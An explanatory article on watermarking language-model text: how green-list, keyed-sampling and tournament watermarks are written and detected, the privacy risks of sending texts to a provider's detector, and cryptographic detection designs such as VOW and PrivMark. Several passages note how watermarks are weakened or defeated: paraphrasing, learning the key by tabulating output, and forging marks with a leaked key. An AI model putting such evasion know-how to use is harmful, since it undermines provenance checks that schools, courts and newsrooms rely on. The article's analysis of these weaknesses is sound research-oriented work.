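# Text watermarking as a default: the privacy of detection and the loss of quality in precise tasks

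## How a text watermark is written and read

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but a program that holds a secret number, the watermark key, can test a passage for the pattern and estimate the likelihood that a particular model helped write it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce prose that is hard to tell from a person's, and schools, newspapers and courts have reason to want to know where a passage came from. In 2026 several large providers began to watermark their models' text, mainly because European Union law now requires it.

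Providers differ on whether to put a hidden watermark in all model-written text by default. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses a variant of Google DeepMind's watermark SynthID-Text and applies it to all text from supported models worldwide, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that users cannot turn it off. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI had a narrower plan, which was to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let developers who build on its models opt in.

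The main objections to watermarking text by default concern privacy and quality. Checking a text usually means sending it to the company that holds the key, and the text may be confidential. The watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so adding it might damage computer code, arithmetic and other output that has to be exact. The main reply is that a well-designed watermark leaves quality intact and doesn't identify anyone. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) makes both claims for Claude. The claim about quality addresses that objection directly, but the claim about privacy only covers whether a watermark can be traced to the person who used the model, not who gets to see a text when somebody checks it.

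A provider could trace text without a watermark by keeping a copy of everything its models write and searching the copies. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, considered this in his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, but worried that the search results might reveal how other people had been using the model. Software that guesses from style needs no archive, but Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call its performance inconsistent and warn that it may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often. A watermark requires neither an archive nor guesses about style, but it changes how the model's words are chosen.

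### Tokens, chance and entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Vocabularies typically contain 50,000 tokens or more (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, 2023). A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again.

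Anthropic's explanation uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey" and will almost certainly not be "sugary". The model uses a random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey".

Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so the lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the choice involves no randomness.

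Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is. For probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p, in bits. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. A 99/1 choice has 0.08 bits, so about twelve of them offer as much room for a watermark as one 50/50 choice. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes the 99/1 choice to roughly 91/9 and increases its entropy to 0.44 bits.

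Precise text tends to leave a model little choice about what comes next. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of the opening of a loop in a programming language, where the first few symbols practically dictate the rest. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Aaronson gave the example of a list of the first 200 prime numbers, where only the spacing might vary a little. Such text is hard to watermark, and hard to attribute in any case, because a person and a machine would produce the same thing.

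### The green list

The method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in January 2023 favours a changing half, or some other share, of the vocabulary. At each step the software does the following:

1. It takes the preceding token, or the last few, together with the key, and computes a seed, a number that starts a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
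3. The software adds a fixed bias δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax to the altered logits and samples as usual.

The seed changes with the preceding words, so the watermark does not permanently favor any word. "Grey" may be on the green list in one sentence and on the red list in the next.

With δ = 2, a common setting in the paper's experiments, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. This bias has far less effect when the model has a clear favourite. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If the model gives a red token 99% and a green one 1%, the red token's probability falls from 99% to 93%.

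To read the mark, the detector rebuilds the green list for each position and counts. Text written without knowledge of the lists should hit green tokens at about the rate γ. For T tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score is the distance between the number of green tokens and the number chance predicts, measured in standard deviations. In a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5), chance predicts 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has z = 4.24, and one with 112 has z = 1.70. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. The first text passes this threshold, and the second rightly falls short, since between 4 and 5% of unmarked texts would score as high.

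The paper's samples show how much the z-score depends on the subject, even with the same watermark at the same strength. A passage about the Bee Gees scored 12.73. A hockey report whose format was full of dates and time zones scored only 2.40, and a set of football quotations that the model seems to have memorised scored −1.13.

The formula is also only an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score produces more false alarms in practice than the formula predicts. Repetition is one cause. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that repeats the name thirty times gains thirty green tokens from one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

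### Aaronson's keyed randomness

Aaronson had worked out a different approach at OpenAI in 2022. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random number used to pick a token. A pseudorandom function takes the last few tokens, a candidate token and the key, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same input always gives the same number. The software then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token.

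Suppose two tokens have r = 0.6 and r = 0.9. If each has a probability of 50%, the rule compares 0.6² = 0.36 with 0.9² = 0.81 and picks the second token. If the first has a probability of 99% and the second 1%, the second token's number is 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is close to zero, so the rule picks the first. It would pick the second only if that token's r were above about 0.995. Averaged over keys, the rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

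The detector recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)). In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens score about 200, give or take 14. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives the distribution of r for chosen tokens, from which one can work out the expected score of marked text. That score is about 300 for two hundred 50/50 choices, far outside the range of chance, but only about 210 for two hundred 99/1 choices, well within that range.

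Aaronson proved that the length of text required for detection grows with one over the square of the average entropy per token, and only logarithmically with the desired confidence. *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) restates this result. The square matters a good deal for code, which often has low entropy. By this bound, text with 0.08 bits per token needs to be around 150 times as long as text with 1 bit per token, whereas a linear relation would make it only about twelve times as long. The difference arises because each near-certain token adds little signal but as much noise as any other token. Sander and colleagues, at Meta, reduce the problem by giving low-entropy tokens less weight in the sum.

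OpenAI built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed enough for a reasonable signal. The company never deployed it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson recalls that the company feared, among other things, that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a competitor. Meta's TextSeal builds on the method but switches at random between two keys, because with a single key the same prompt always yields the same text.

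### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's method, which Dathathri and colleagues described in 2024 and Google uses in Gemini, belongs to the same family. It computes a seed from the key and the preceding tokens (four in the published experiments). The seed feeds several scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The software then draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and has them compete in pairs.

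With three functions there are eight candidates. Suppose the draw for the weather sentence yields "grey" four times, "overcast" three times and "windy" once. In the first round, the software pairs the candidates at random and compares each pair using the first function. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" advances. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random. It compares the four survivors in pairs using the second function and the last two using the third, and the winner becomes the next token. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, all eight candidates are that word more than nine times out of ten, and the tournament then can't affect which word is chosen.

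The detector averages the 0s and 1s that all the functions assign to the tokens of a text. Unmarked text averages one half. The first round alone raises the chance of a 1 from 50% to 62.5% when the model's choice between two tokens is 50/50, but only to 50.5% when it is 99/1. Later rounds add less because each uses up some of the available entropy. Dathathri and colleagues generally ran thirty rounds. The method preserves the model's probabilities on average when each match has two competitors. Using more competitors leaves a stronger mark but removes that guarantee.

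Researchers disagree about whether the tournament or Aaronson's rule leaves the stronger signal. Dathathri and colleagues found the tournament easier to detect than Aaronson's rule, especially at low temperatures, while Sander and colleagues found their refinement of Aaronson's rule easier to detect than the tournament. Each team was testing its own method. Neither method can mark text at temperature zero, because there is no random draw to replace. The green list can, because its bias may make a close second choice the most likely word, but this changes the word the model writes.

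### What a detector can report

All three methods, as described so far, are zero-bit watermarks, which indicate only that a given model was involved. A multi-bit watermark carries a message, such as a user number. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes a design that adds a piece of the message to the seed, along with the key and the preceding tokens, so that the message helps determine which tokens are green. The claim that a watermark does not identify the user holds for a zero-bit mark with one key for all users. A provider that gave each customer a separate key could identify customers without embedding a message.

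A detector's threshold sets both its false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts it wrongly reports as marked, and its true positive rate, the share of marked texts it catches. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with passages of about 200 tokens, γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of marked texts at a threshold of z = 4 and 97.8% at z = 5. With the bias halved to δ = 1, it caught 76.7% and 50.4% at the same thresholds. The detector flagged no human text in these runs, but each run had only about 500 texts, too few to confirm a false positive rate of three in 100,000.

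When few texts are marked, even a low false positive rate can make many of a detector's flags wrong. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false positives. Among 1,000 essays of that length, 50 of them marked, such a detector would flag about 40 marked essays and nine or ten unmarked ones, so roughly one flag in five would be wrong.

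Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly picked marked text scores higher than a randomly picked unmarked one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still be of little practical use. Suppose marked programs of 200 tokens average 112 green tokens, unmarked ones average 100, and both have a standard deviation of 7.07. The AUROC is then 0.88, but a threshold with 1% false positives catches only about a quarter of the marked programs, and a threshold of z = 4 catches about one in a hundred.

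### One key for writing and reading

In each of these methods, the detector repeats part of the calculation used to generate the text. It recomputes the seed from the key and the last few tokens, then looks up the next token's score. Detection takes little compute because it needs neither the prompt nor the model. It does require the key, which can be used for more than detection.

In the AXRP interview, Aaronson said that a published key would let anyone run a detector without OpenAI's server. It would also let a cheat keep altering a text until the detector no longer flagged it, and let a malicious competitor write something vile with OpenAI's mark in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues allow for both a public detector that platforms can run themselves and a private one behind the provider's interface. Providers have chosen private detection because of what a leaked key would permit, not because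 the mathematics requires it. Anthropic currently offers detection in a private preview to eligible organisations, and Aaronson complains that Google has been stingy with access to its detector.

An attacker who collects enough output can learn some of the secret by tabulating which words tend to follow which. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a seed that depends on one preceding token, a complete table requires 2.5 billion tokens by Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula; with four preceding tokens, it requires about 3 × 10²³. The drawback of a long window is that changing one word also changes the seeds of several words after it.

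People without the key can only test for a watermark indirectly. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to determine from prompts and answers alone whether Claude's text carries a watermark. Ten configurations of a published test found no sign of one in a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in word choice that might come from the watermark, but the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An open model without a watermark also showed a shift of similar size.

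Anyone without the key therefore depends on the key holder to check a text. Duan and colleagues stress that a court cannot tell whether the company ran the test faithfully without seeing the key. Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) add in *DHMARK* that a third party who has to query the provider's private detector may expose the text it wants to check. The privacy objection rests on this risk.

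## What a detection request reveals, and to whom

The privacy objection is about what a company running a watermark detector could learn from the texts people ask it to check. It is based on analysis of how private detection works, not on documented leaks or misuse, and does not depend on any wrongdoing by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

Suppose an engineer writes a confidential 3,000-word report about a fault in her employer's unreleased product. The employer requires staff to disclose any use of AI. Her manager suspects that a chatbot wrote part of the report and submits it to the detector run by the chatbot's provider. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang et al., 2026) calls this kind of check a first-party provenance audit, because the organisation examines documents it already holds, such as internal reports and proprietary code. Few employers could do this with Claude today because Anthropic opens its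 detector only to selected organisations, but it plans to expand access.

### The text

The manager's request gives the operator the full text of the report, the identity of the account that submitted it, the time and the result. Google's SynthID detector, for example, is a portal where users upload whatever they want to check, according to Luan and colleagues.

The operator needs the words themselves because the detector scores each token using the tokens before it (four in the published version of SynthID-Text). The manager could split the report into overlapping five-token pieces and send them in random order, but neighboring pieces would share four tokens, so the operator could reassemble most of the report.

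Taking out only the names weakens the watermark less. Each replaced token spoils its own score and the scores of the next four. If the manager replaces 30 scattered one-token names in a passage of 1,000 tokens, about 150 scores turn into noise and the watermark's signal drops by about 15%. In a long passage, the watermark can usually still be detected after that loss. But names are often not the confidential part, and the report would still describe the fault. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, by Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, gives the example of a person who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of someone's medical record but may not want to share the summary with anyone.

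The engineer's manager can submit the report without asking her, and she may never learn that another company has received it. The operator receives the report whether or not she used AI, because it needs the text to check for the mark. If the employer checks 1,000 reports and 50 of them carry the mark, it has also disclosed 950 unmarked reports.

Checking a text may also require disclosing it several times, because a provider's key detects only that provider's watermark. A manager who doesn't know which chatbot the engineer might have used would have to send the report to each provider in turn, trying the next one after each negative result.

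If the provider's model did write the report, the check discloses less, since the provider produced those words. The provider still learns what the engineer added or changed and which company now holds the text, and it may get back a text it had deleted. Luan and colleagues point out that a provider has its own reason to avoid receiving such texts, because it must protect any that are confidential.

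### The person who checks

If a manufacturer's report leaks, a journalist may want to check whether a chatbot made it up. When she submits it to the chatbot operator's detector, the operator learns that her newspaper has the document, probably before the manufacturer does. If she submits only certain pages, or several versions, the operator can also see which parts she doubts. The newsroom doesn't control the operator's record of her request, and anyone seeking that record would send a legal demand to the operator, not to the newspaper. If only a few people had access to the report, its contents might then help to identify her source.

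Organisations have to apply for access to Anthropic's detector, so the company would normally know who is making a request. Fu and colleagues list universities, journalists, online marketplaces, courts and independent auditors among those who should be able to check a watermark. Several of these may be investigating someone when they run a check, and sometimes they will be investigating the provider itself.

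If the engineer's report blames the fault on software that the provider's model wrote, and the manager submits the faulty code, the provider learns of a possible claim against it before the manufacturer has made one. The provider also runs the test that would show whether its model was involved. Fairoze and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, because a court should not have to ask a company accused of generating a text whether the text carries the company's watermark. Luan and colleagues designed their system assuming that the detection service may be dishonest, partly because it may have a stake in the outcome.

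*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a certified auditor without the watermark key run detection instead of the provider. The auditor collects marked and unmarked samples from the provider's model, trains another model to tell them apart, and tests which group a submitted text resembles more closely. Courts and online platforms would no longer have to take the provider's word for the result, but the auditor would still receive the whole text and know who had sent it. The method also needs the provider's help, since the auditor must be able to switch the watermark on and off to collect the samples.

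### The person who used the model

By Anthropic's account, Claude's zero-bit watermark doesn't identify the user, but a provider may have another way to do so. Suppose the engineer did use a chatbot, on her private account, to draft two pages of the report. When the manager submits it, the provider has the text in hand and may also have a log of the conversation in which its model wrote those pages. An ordinary text search could connect the two:

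1. The operator takes a run of words from the submitted report.
2. It searches the stored conversations for the same words.
3. It looks up the account to which the matching conversation belongs.

None of these steps uses the watermark. If the logs include what users type, the search would even find a report that the engineer wrote herself and pasted into the chatbot for proofreading.

The first two steps work well in practice. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested the kind of archive search that Aaronson had considered at OpenAI. Unedited outputs always matched. They then had another model paraphrase some of the outputs and checked the paraphrases against a database of 15 million texts, with the threshold set for 1% false positives. The search still detected 97.3% of the paraphrases when the texts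 imitated books and 80.4% when they imitated Wikipedia.

Paraphrasing therefore hides a text from a watermark detector better than from a search of logged outputs. In a smaller test with long answers written by GPT2-XL, the search caught 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased answers, while a green-list watermark detector caught 55.8%. The search worked best with 50 or more tokens, and it found less than a quarter of paraphrased passages when the query was 20 words long. Storage was not much of an obstacle, since Krishna and colleagues estimated that a month of ChatGPT's output in 2023 would take up 5 terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard disk.

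A match on ordinary prose would usually point to a single conversation. If every token is a 50/50 choice, two people who enter the same prompt have about one chance in 10¹⁵ of getting the same 50 tokens. If every choice is 99/1, the chance is about 37%. A routine piece of code might therefore match many accounts, so precise text gives its users some protection from this kind of search. A famous text that the model has memorised also gives some protection. Krishna and colleagues mention the Gettysburg Address, which a log search would attribute to the model if it had ever recited it.

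To identify the engineer, the provider must still have the conversation when the manager submits the report. It must have kept the link to her account, and it must be able to search all accounts by content. How long it keeps conversations depends on the product. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Anthropic's *API and data retention* give these standard periods:

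| Conversation | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, consumer chat | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models from version 5 | 30 days |
| Claude API, other models | Not kept by default |

For the last row, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a different rule, deletion within 30 days. All these periods have exceptions. Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy. If users allow it to train on their chats, it may keep copies without identifying details for up to five years. The lack of those details would make the third step harder.

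If the engineer deleted her chat the next day and her manager submitted the report six weeks later, the log would normally be gone. If she left the chat in her account, the provider could find it a year later. However, OpenAI exempts chats from its 30-day deletion rule if it has to keep them for legal or security reasons. In 2025 it confirmed that it had been preserving deleted and temporary chats because of a court order in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, VentureBeat reported.

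Outsiders know little about whether providers can search all their logs by content. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant for an OpenAI user's data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the suspected administrator of several child-abuse sites, who described his use of ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The government asked OpenAI for the account that had produced them, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn considers this warrant suitably narrow because it concerned one person and quoted long, distinctive text, but she expects broader ones to follow. She leaves open how OpenAI searches for a prompt or response when a warrant names no account, and how far back it can search.

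OpenAI has also started with an operation's use of ChatGPT and looked for the text it published. In its description of a covert campaign to promote Russia, OpenAI says it identified posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram that the campaign had used ChatGPT to write. A detection request would reverse the order by giving the company the text first.

The engineer's manager could not get her name from OpenAI just by asking. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives user data to US authorities, except in emergencies, and a private employer cannot compel disclosure on its own. If she had used an account provided by her employer, however, the employer might be able to read the chats through the provider's compliance tools and would not need a detector.

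Log matching is thus a risk of keeping logs, and it would exist without watermarking. An investigator with a warrant and a copy of the report could already have the provider search its logs. A detector makes it easier for the provider to match texts to its logs, because it brings in texts the provider would otherwise never see and its results show which of them are worth looking up.

### Marks that carry a user number

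A multi-bit watermark can identify the user without any log. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) designed one for this purpose in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*. Their example is a ChatGPT-powered bot that runs romance scams. The victims are unlikely to check messages for a watermark, and if one messaging platform detects and bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. Ordinary detection is enough to filter spam, but to stop the scammer, the provider has to know which account the bot is using.

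Cohen and colleagues give each user a number, so that the detector doesn't have to try a separate key for every user on every text. ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time. Twenty-eight binary digits are enough to number 180 million users. The provider creates two keys for each digit, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks a user's text with the 28 keys for the digits of that user's number. The detector tries all 56 keys and reads the number from the ones that match the text.

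This simple version fails if users combine their outputs. If users 0011 and 0101 each write half of a document, the detector may find either value for the two middle digits, where their numbers differ. It could read 0001 or 0111, which may belong to somebody else. Cohen and colleagues solve the problem with fingerprinting codes, which film distributors can use to trace leaked copies. These codes are longer than plain user numbers. If a limited number of users combine their outputs, the scheme guarantees that the provider can identify at least one of them and will almost never accuse an innocent user, but it does not guarantee that the provider can identify the rest.

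Tracing takes much more text than detection. The amount grows in proportion to the number of digits and faster than the square of the number of people who combine their outputs. Under the bound Cohen and colleagues prove, tracing a group of four takes about sixteen times as much text as tracing a group of two. The same watermark can therefore show that a model wrote a short message without showing who asked for it.

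A tracing watermark would help identify an anonymous writer as well as a scammer. Suppose the engineer decides to publish her findings anonymously and asks a chatbot to rewrite them so that colleagues won't recognise her style. If the chatbot adds a user number by default, the published text contains a link to her account. The provider could identify her if a court ordered it to, and a dishonest employee with access to the key and the list of users could do so without an order. Deleting the chat might protect her from log matching, but it wouldn't remove the number from the published text. The link lasts as long as the provider keeps the keys and the list. The engineer probably opened her account with her own name and bank card, so she may be easier to trace than a careful scammer who used a stolen identity.

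A user can't tell from the text whether its watermark contains a user number. Cohen and colleagues designed their watermark so that nobody without the key can distinguish marked text from unmarked text. This protects quality, but it also means a provider could switch from a zero-bit mark to one with user numbers without customers noticing any difference in the output. Users have to take the provider's word that the mark doesn't identify anyone.

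Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, instead reduce what a single text can reveal. They write that Anthropic's introduction of watermarks led to accusations of surveillance and of concentrating power, and that some users now rewrite their text to avoid detection. This shows that people object, but not how many. The complaints they describe are more about tracking the use of AI than about sending documents to a detector.

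The paper's watermark gives a whole text one colour instead of colouring each token. The model writes a complete answer, and a calculation with the key assigns it green or red with equal probability. The software returns every green answer but only some red ones, 37% at the setting the paper calls ε = 1. When it rejects a red answer, the model writes another. At this setting, about 73% of marked texts are green, compared with 50% of unmarked ones.

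Her manager would learn very little from the colour of the engineer's report. If he had thought there was a 50% chance that she had used the model, a green result would raise his estimate to 59% and a red one would lower it to 35%. The colours are more informative across many reports. In tests with 2,000 texts at this setting, Han and Hashimoto could usually estimate the share of marked texts to within about seven percentage points. An employer could therefore estimate how common AI use is among its staff without accusing anyone. Whoever holds the key would still need the texts to find their colours, so the design protects the AI user but not the confidential report.

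### Consent, deletion and other detectors

Private detection is optional for the manager, as its defenders can point out, but not for the engineer. An employer could give her a choice by requiring her consent before any check. It could also send only part of the report. By Rijo's figures, OpenAI's detector catches most marked passages of 200 tokens, so a manager might submit the 300 least sensitive words out of 3,000. The other 2,700 would stay private, but the manager would learn nothing about who wrote them.

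Operators can also delete a text as soon as they have checked it, since the calculation is short and needs no permanent copy. Immediate deletion would greatly reduce the harm from a later break-in and leave little for a court to demand. It would not prevent the operator from reading the text or searching its logs while it has a copy, and the person who submits the text can't confirm the deletion. Anthropic offers some API customers the option of having no prompts or responses stored, but the list of eligible features in its *API and data retention* doesn't include the watermark detector.

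The most persuasive reply is that commercial AI-text detectors also receive whole documents. Anthropic explains that services such as Pangram have no watermark key and look for typical AI phrasing, so they need to read the text. If the manager would otherwise have used one of these services, sending the report to the watermark detector instead doesn't increase the number of companies that see it.

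A commercial detection service, however, has no record of what a chatbot wrote for whom, so it can't match the report to the engineer's account. It is also less likely than the chatbot's provider to have a stake in whether that chatbot wrote the text. An employer that wants to keep its documents in-house can run style-based detection software on its own computers, but it needs the key holder to read a private watermark. A provider could make it harder to match reports to accounts by keeping its detector separate from its conversation logs, but the manager would have to trust that it had done so.

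## Detection methods that keep the text private

A company can check a text for its own watermark without receiving the text. Cryptographic methods can apply one party's secret key to another party's data while keeping each hidden from the other side, and researchers have adapted several of these methods to watermarks. Some designs hide the text from the key holder or don't need a key holder. Others only make the key holder's verdict easier to trust, which doesn't help a manager worried about exposing a confidential report.

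### Hiding the text from the key holder

Luan and colleagues' VOW is a green-list watermark with a detector that works on disguised input. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' version, the detector has to look up each token in a long secret list, and doing this privately would take more computation the larger the vocabulary is. VOW instead computes a single number from the key, the two preceding tokens and the token itself, and the token is green if the number falls in the lower half of its range.

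Detection therefore takes one keyed calculation for each three-token stretch of a text. Before using the watermark, the provider publishes a signed record that fixes its public key (a number derived from the secret key), the way to split a text into tokens, and the statistical test. When the engineer's manager wants to check her report, the exchange runs as follows:

1. His software lists every distinct three-token stretch in the report and turns each one into a number with a hash function, a public formula whose outputs look random.
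2. It blinds each number by raising it to a random power and sends the blinded numbers to the provider.
3. The provider raises each blinded number to the power of its secret key. It returns the results with a proof that it used the key from its published record.
4. The manager's software checks the proof and removes the blinding.
5. It hashes each unblinded number together with its stretch of text to get the colour, counts the green stretches and applies the test.

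An example with small numbers shows how the manager's software removes the blinding. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. Suppose a stretch of the report hashes to 4 and the software picks 3 as the blinding exponent. It computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The provider's key is 5, so it computes 18⁵ and returns the remainder, 3. The software raises this to the power of 4 and gets 81, which leaves 12. Applying the provider's key to the original hash gives the same result, since 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves 12. The exponent 4 undoes the exponent 3 because 3 × 4 = 12 and the powers of the hash repeat every 11 steps, so raising the hash to the twelfth power leaves it unchanged.

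The provider sees only the 18 and can't work out the 4 from it, because a hash of 2 with a blinding exponent of 6 would also have produced 18, as would each of the other eight possible hashes with a suitable exponent. The manager doesn't learn the key either. With numbers this small, anyone could find the 5 by trial, but the numbers used in practice have more than 70 digits.

Without the proof in step 3, a provider with a stake in the result could send back wrong numbers. In the example, the published record might contain 9, because 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9. The proof shows that the same power turns 2 into 9 and 18 into 3, without revealing the power. One short proof covers all the stretches in a request. The provider can still refuse to answer, but its chance of passing off a false answer as true is negligible.

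The manager's software does the counting, so the provider doesn't learn whether the report carries the mark. Without the text or the result, the provider can't search its logs for the report or use the result to choose which requests to examine more closely.

If the engineer disputes the result, the manager can give a court the report, the exchange with the provider and the blinding exponents. The court can repeat the whole calculation without the key or the provider's help. The manager decides who sees the report, but he could abuse that freedom. Luan and colleagues warn that someone might test only a short excerpt to get a negative result, or try several published records and report the one that gives a positive. They recommend that an organisation decide which text and which record to use before it runs a check.

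Luan and colleagues tested VOW with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and set the threshold for one false positive in 100,000. A text with 200 distinct stretches then needs at least 131 green ones to be flagged. They ran the detector on a million unmarked web texts, enough to confirm such a low rate, and it wrongly flagged 6, compared with the 10 expected at that threshold. It caught 99.4% of marked texts with 200 tokens and 93.6% of those with 100.

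A check also requires little computation or data transfer. The calculations for 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds, excluding transfer time. The exchange uses about 13.5 times as much data as the text itself, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte for a 3,000-word report.

The green list can affect the quality of what the model writes, but blinding can't, because it happens only when somebody checks a text. VOW lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 81.1% to 78.0%, and on the HumanEval programming problems from 54.9% to 50.0%. With a slightly weaker bias, the scores were 78.5% and 53.7%, and the detector still caught 98.7% of 200-token texts. Two ordinary green lists without blinding scored lower on both sets. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop to 50.0% is a difference of eight problems and may partly be chance.

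The provider still learns which account sent a request, when it arrived and how many distinct stretches the text contains. The journalist with the leaked report would therefore reveal that her newspaper was checking a text of a certain length. The exact count could also give the provider weak evidence of which document she had, if it already suspected one and could get a copy to compare. Dummy stretches would obscure the count and an anonymous account would hide the newspaper's identity, but VOW provides neither.

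Like other watermarks, VOW's is hard to detect after paraphrasing. When another language model paraphrased marked texts, the detector caught fewer than 10% of them, even with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives.

Secure multi-party computation is a more general way to hide a text. Several computers jointly calculate a result from data that no single computer can read. *PrivMark* (Fargues, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both writing and detecting a watermark. The software splits every number into three random-looking parts that add up to the original modulo a fixed number. Modulo 100, for instance, 42 might become 71, 88 and 83, which add up to 242. Each of three computers holds two of the parts. The parts on one computer reveal nothing about the number, but any two computers could reconstruct it.

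PrivMark's privacy therefore depends on three operators following the protocol and not colluding. If a provider ran all three computers, it could read everything. One computer starts out with the text to be checked, so it would have to belong to the manager or someone he trusts.

PrivMark uses a different kind of watermark, PostMark. A language model rewrites a finished text to include certain words, which the software picks with a secret table. The detector looks for those words or close equivalents and reports a mark if it finds more than 45% of them. To identify close equivalents, it has to run a neural network, which is slow on split numbers. A check took 1.17 seconds without protection, 172 seconds with all three parties on one machine, and 67 minutes under long-distance network conditions. The computers exchanged about 27 gigabytes of data per check. VOW is much faster because its provider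 only has to raise numbers to a power.

Fargues and colleagues tested about 70 sample texts and got the same detection rates with and without the protection: 100% for unaltered texts, 91.2% after paraphrasing and 79.4% after someone had removed some of the marked words. The watermark was much less reliable than VOW's, with false positives on 13.2% of unrelated texts. At that rate, a detector would wrongly flag about 125 of 950 unmarked essays. The only evidence on text quality is a sample output from GPT-2, an old model, which was identical with and without the protection.

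PrivMark also requires the person checking a text to supply the list of words to look for. This suits a company that wants to prove a leaked document is its own, which is the example Fargues and colleagues give. The engineer's manager doesn't know whether a model marked her report, so he has no such list.

### Removing the central detector

If people could run the detector on their own computers, they wouldn't have to send the text to anyone. The provider wouldn't even know that a manager had checked a report or that a newspaper had a document. But it is difficult to publish a detector without also giving people the means to write the watermark.

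Fairoze and colleagues use digital signatures to keep the text private during detection. A signer creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with a public key, which can't be used to create signatures. In their watermark, the model writes an opening stretch of text as usual. The software hashes and signs that stretch, then hides the signature in the tokens that follow, one bit at a time. To hide a 1, the software has the model write a short block of tokens, then runs the block through a public hash function that gives either 0 or 1. If the result is 0, the software discards the block and the model writes another. "Grey and windy" might give 0 and "overcast with some wind" might give 1. A reader's software can later recompute the bits, reassemble the signature and verify it.

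This method fails where the model has no real choice of next word. Fairoze and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period, the Tyrannosaurus. The next word is almost certain to be "Rex", so if "Rex" gives the wrong bit, the software has no sensible alternative and lets the error stand. It stores the signature in an error-correcting code, whose redundancy can repair a limited number of wrong bits. A long run of predictable program code or figures could exceed that limit.

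Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody can produce a text with a valid mark except by copying a long stretch of marked text. They also prove that nobody without the public key can tell marked text from the model's ordinary output, assuming the model has enough choice in every block. They report that their experiments support both claims.

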